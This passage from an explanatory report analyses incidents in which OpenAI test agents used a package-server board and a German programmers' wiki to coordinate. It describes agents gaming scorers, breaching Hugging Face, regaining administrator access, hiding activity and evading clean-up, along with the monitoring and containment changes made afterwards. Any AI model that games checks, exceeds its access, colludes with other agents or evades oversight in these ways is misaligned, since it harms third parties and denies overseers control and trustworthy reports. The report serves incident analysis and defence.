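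People at OpenAI looked into all three warnings, and on 27 June the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board. Reviewer overload therefore does not explain the early failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand its significance. It accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

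The responders seem to have treated each warning as a technical fault with a technical remedy. A larger audit budget would not have changed that. Someone with the authority to stop the test needed to ask why separate agents were writing to each other at all.

Counting the agents that wrote messages on the package server could have prompted that question. The agents needed the server only to download software, yet more than 50 of them were writing to it within hours of the main board's first message. An alarm set at Earlybird's threshold of 30 senders would have gone off about two days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face. Counting repeated passages might have worked less well, because the agents mostly wrote their own messages.

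Tracking only the overall rate of misbehaviour can hide a rise in serious cases. OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model for unauthorised communication between agents. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

### Shared text without a planted injection

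METR found that the agents that joined the attack recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Unlike injected agents, they did not mistake a stranger's text for their user's instructions. They joined because they thought the board's work on cheating would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers".

Text from other agents still contributed to the misbehavior. OpenAI names three conditions that combined: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goal. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator, sometimes passed on by other agents that delegated part of their own assignments.

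Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after hundreds of runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that METR had identified. This might mean that isolating a few well-connected agents can slow a large group. But the coordinators' absence may have mattered little, because so many other runs ended too and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for.

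Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. This figure doesn't measure how likely an ordinary agent is to obey such a message, because these agents had already found the board, and most had come looking for ways to cheat. They also ran without the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its public products. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, giving a model the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test set-up.

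The incident also doesn't fit the usual picture of scheming, in which a model acts only rarely. About 700 agents acted within a few days, using means that OpenAI had not allowed to pursue a goal it had given them, which was to get a passing score. They tried to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI says they were highly explicit about this in their written reasoning. So an operator can face thousands of harmful actions at once even if no attacker has planted anything.

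The remedy also differs. Deleting every copy of a planted injection removes the cause. OpenAI removed the earlier board when it rebuilt the package server on 5 and 6 July, but agents started a new one on 8 July, the day after the cyber tests resumed. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the earlier boards, and it believes this training rewarded improvised communication. The habit was therefore probably in the model's weights, which deleting files does not change.

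On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Old messages and files can therefore help later agents even when they contain no instructions to pass anything on.

### A programmers' wiki in Germany

The second incident took place on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki and turned it into a message board where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

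Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the edits in late August while searching the web for unauthorised behaviour by agents. Willison summarises the timeline in their report. Agents posted test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began adding lists of links to the dormant DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week.

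The activity continued after the moderator's deletions. By 19 June the agents had noticed the deletions and were creating backup pages, and one message included directions on where to look if its page disappeared. Nobody had planted that message as an injection, but like a self-propagating injection, it helped the shared text survive a clean-up.

The number of agents that took part is unclear. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, signed with 3,700 different names, but the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several. The average is about five messages per name, compared with about 58 messages and files per agent on the board in the Hugging Face case. The wiki agents may have run for less time or changed names often.

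The researchers had only indirect evidence of who ran the agents. About half the agents used names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

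Seetharaman and Satter's sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. They also said some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident.

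A volunteer moderator was the first to notice, nine days after the links began to appear. The moderator could see the messages but not the agents' logs, and had no obvious way to find their operator. The researchers reached the site about three months after the links began, although it was public the whole time. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that after the wiki became known, volunteers kept finding more places where agents had gathered.

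### Changes in monitoring

Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning focused more on its staff's coding agents than on training and tests. The company has since extended this monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors look at sequences of activity as well as single actions.

OpenAI also now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

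The most important change may be the new rule that staff must pause a test after an alert unless they have evidence that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

Together, the two time limits allow about an hour. That is too slow if an operator has to isolate agents one at a time and each infects 2.5 others an hour, as in the earlier example. It is fast enough if staff can stop the whole affected group at once, since an outbreak in that example takes about 110 minutes to reach 1% of the fleet. OpenAI is developing tools that would let it stop a whole group by halting tests by workload, type of agent or task.

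Other changes resemble the methods for finding and containing a worm. OpenAI is adding deceptive tripwires to its research systems, similar to the decoy agents described earlier. Its new rules for escalating incidents will list unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate test runs as a warning sign in itself. It also plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which could make one agent's message less likely to change another's behaviour.

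OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. But the company made this judgement about an incident it already understood, and it has not said how many false alarms the system raises. If false alarms are common, a rule that pauses work whenever staff are unsure will cause many needless delays, and staff may start dismissing alerts too readily.

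Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, when its response may have been slower.

### Self-propagating injections outside tests

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of a planted injection spreading from agent to agent through an organisation's ordinary work. Researchers have shown that this can happen in live products, and people have placed injections where real agents could read them, but these were separate cases.

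| Case | Did text pass from agent to agent? | Did it happen outside a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot for Word worm | Yes, from one document to the next | Only as a demonstration on the live product |
| OpenAI's self-replicating injections | One agent reproduced the text | No, only in simulation |
| Injections that Google and Forcepoint found on the web | No evidence of copying | Yes |
| Mind viruses on Moltbook | Some agents reposted a message | Yes, but activity soon stopped |
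| Hugging Face intrusion and German wiki | Yes, but agents wrote the messages themselves | Yes, with no planted injection |

Moltbook comes closest, because agents on a live network repeated a message that seemed designed to spread. But it is unclear whether the agents that reposted it would have acted on it elsewhere.

The two columns are easy to confuse in news coverage. A demonstration on a live product shows that the product has a weakness, which the vendor often confirms, but not that anyone has exploited it. A vendor's statement that it saw no effects outside its own simulation covers only activity the vendor can observe. To confirm real spread, an investigator would have to show that one agent read a planted injection and passed it to a second agent, which then passed it on. That requires logs from both agents, which may belong to different companies.

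The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. OpenAI needed more than a week to recognise an attack by its own agents, even though it had their full records, and thousands of messages on a public wiki went unexplained for about three months. A slow worm in private documents or mailboxes would be harder to find than either. The first person to notice a copy might delete it as spam, as the wiki's moderator did.
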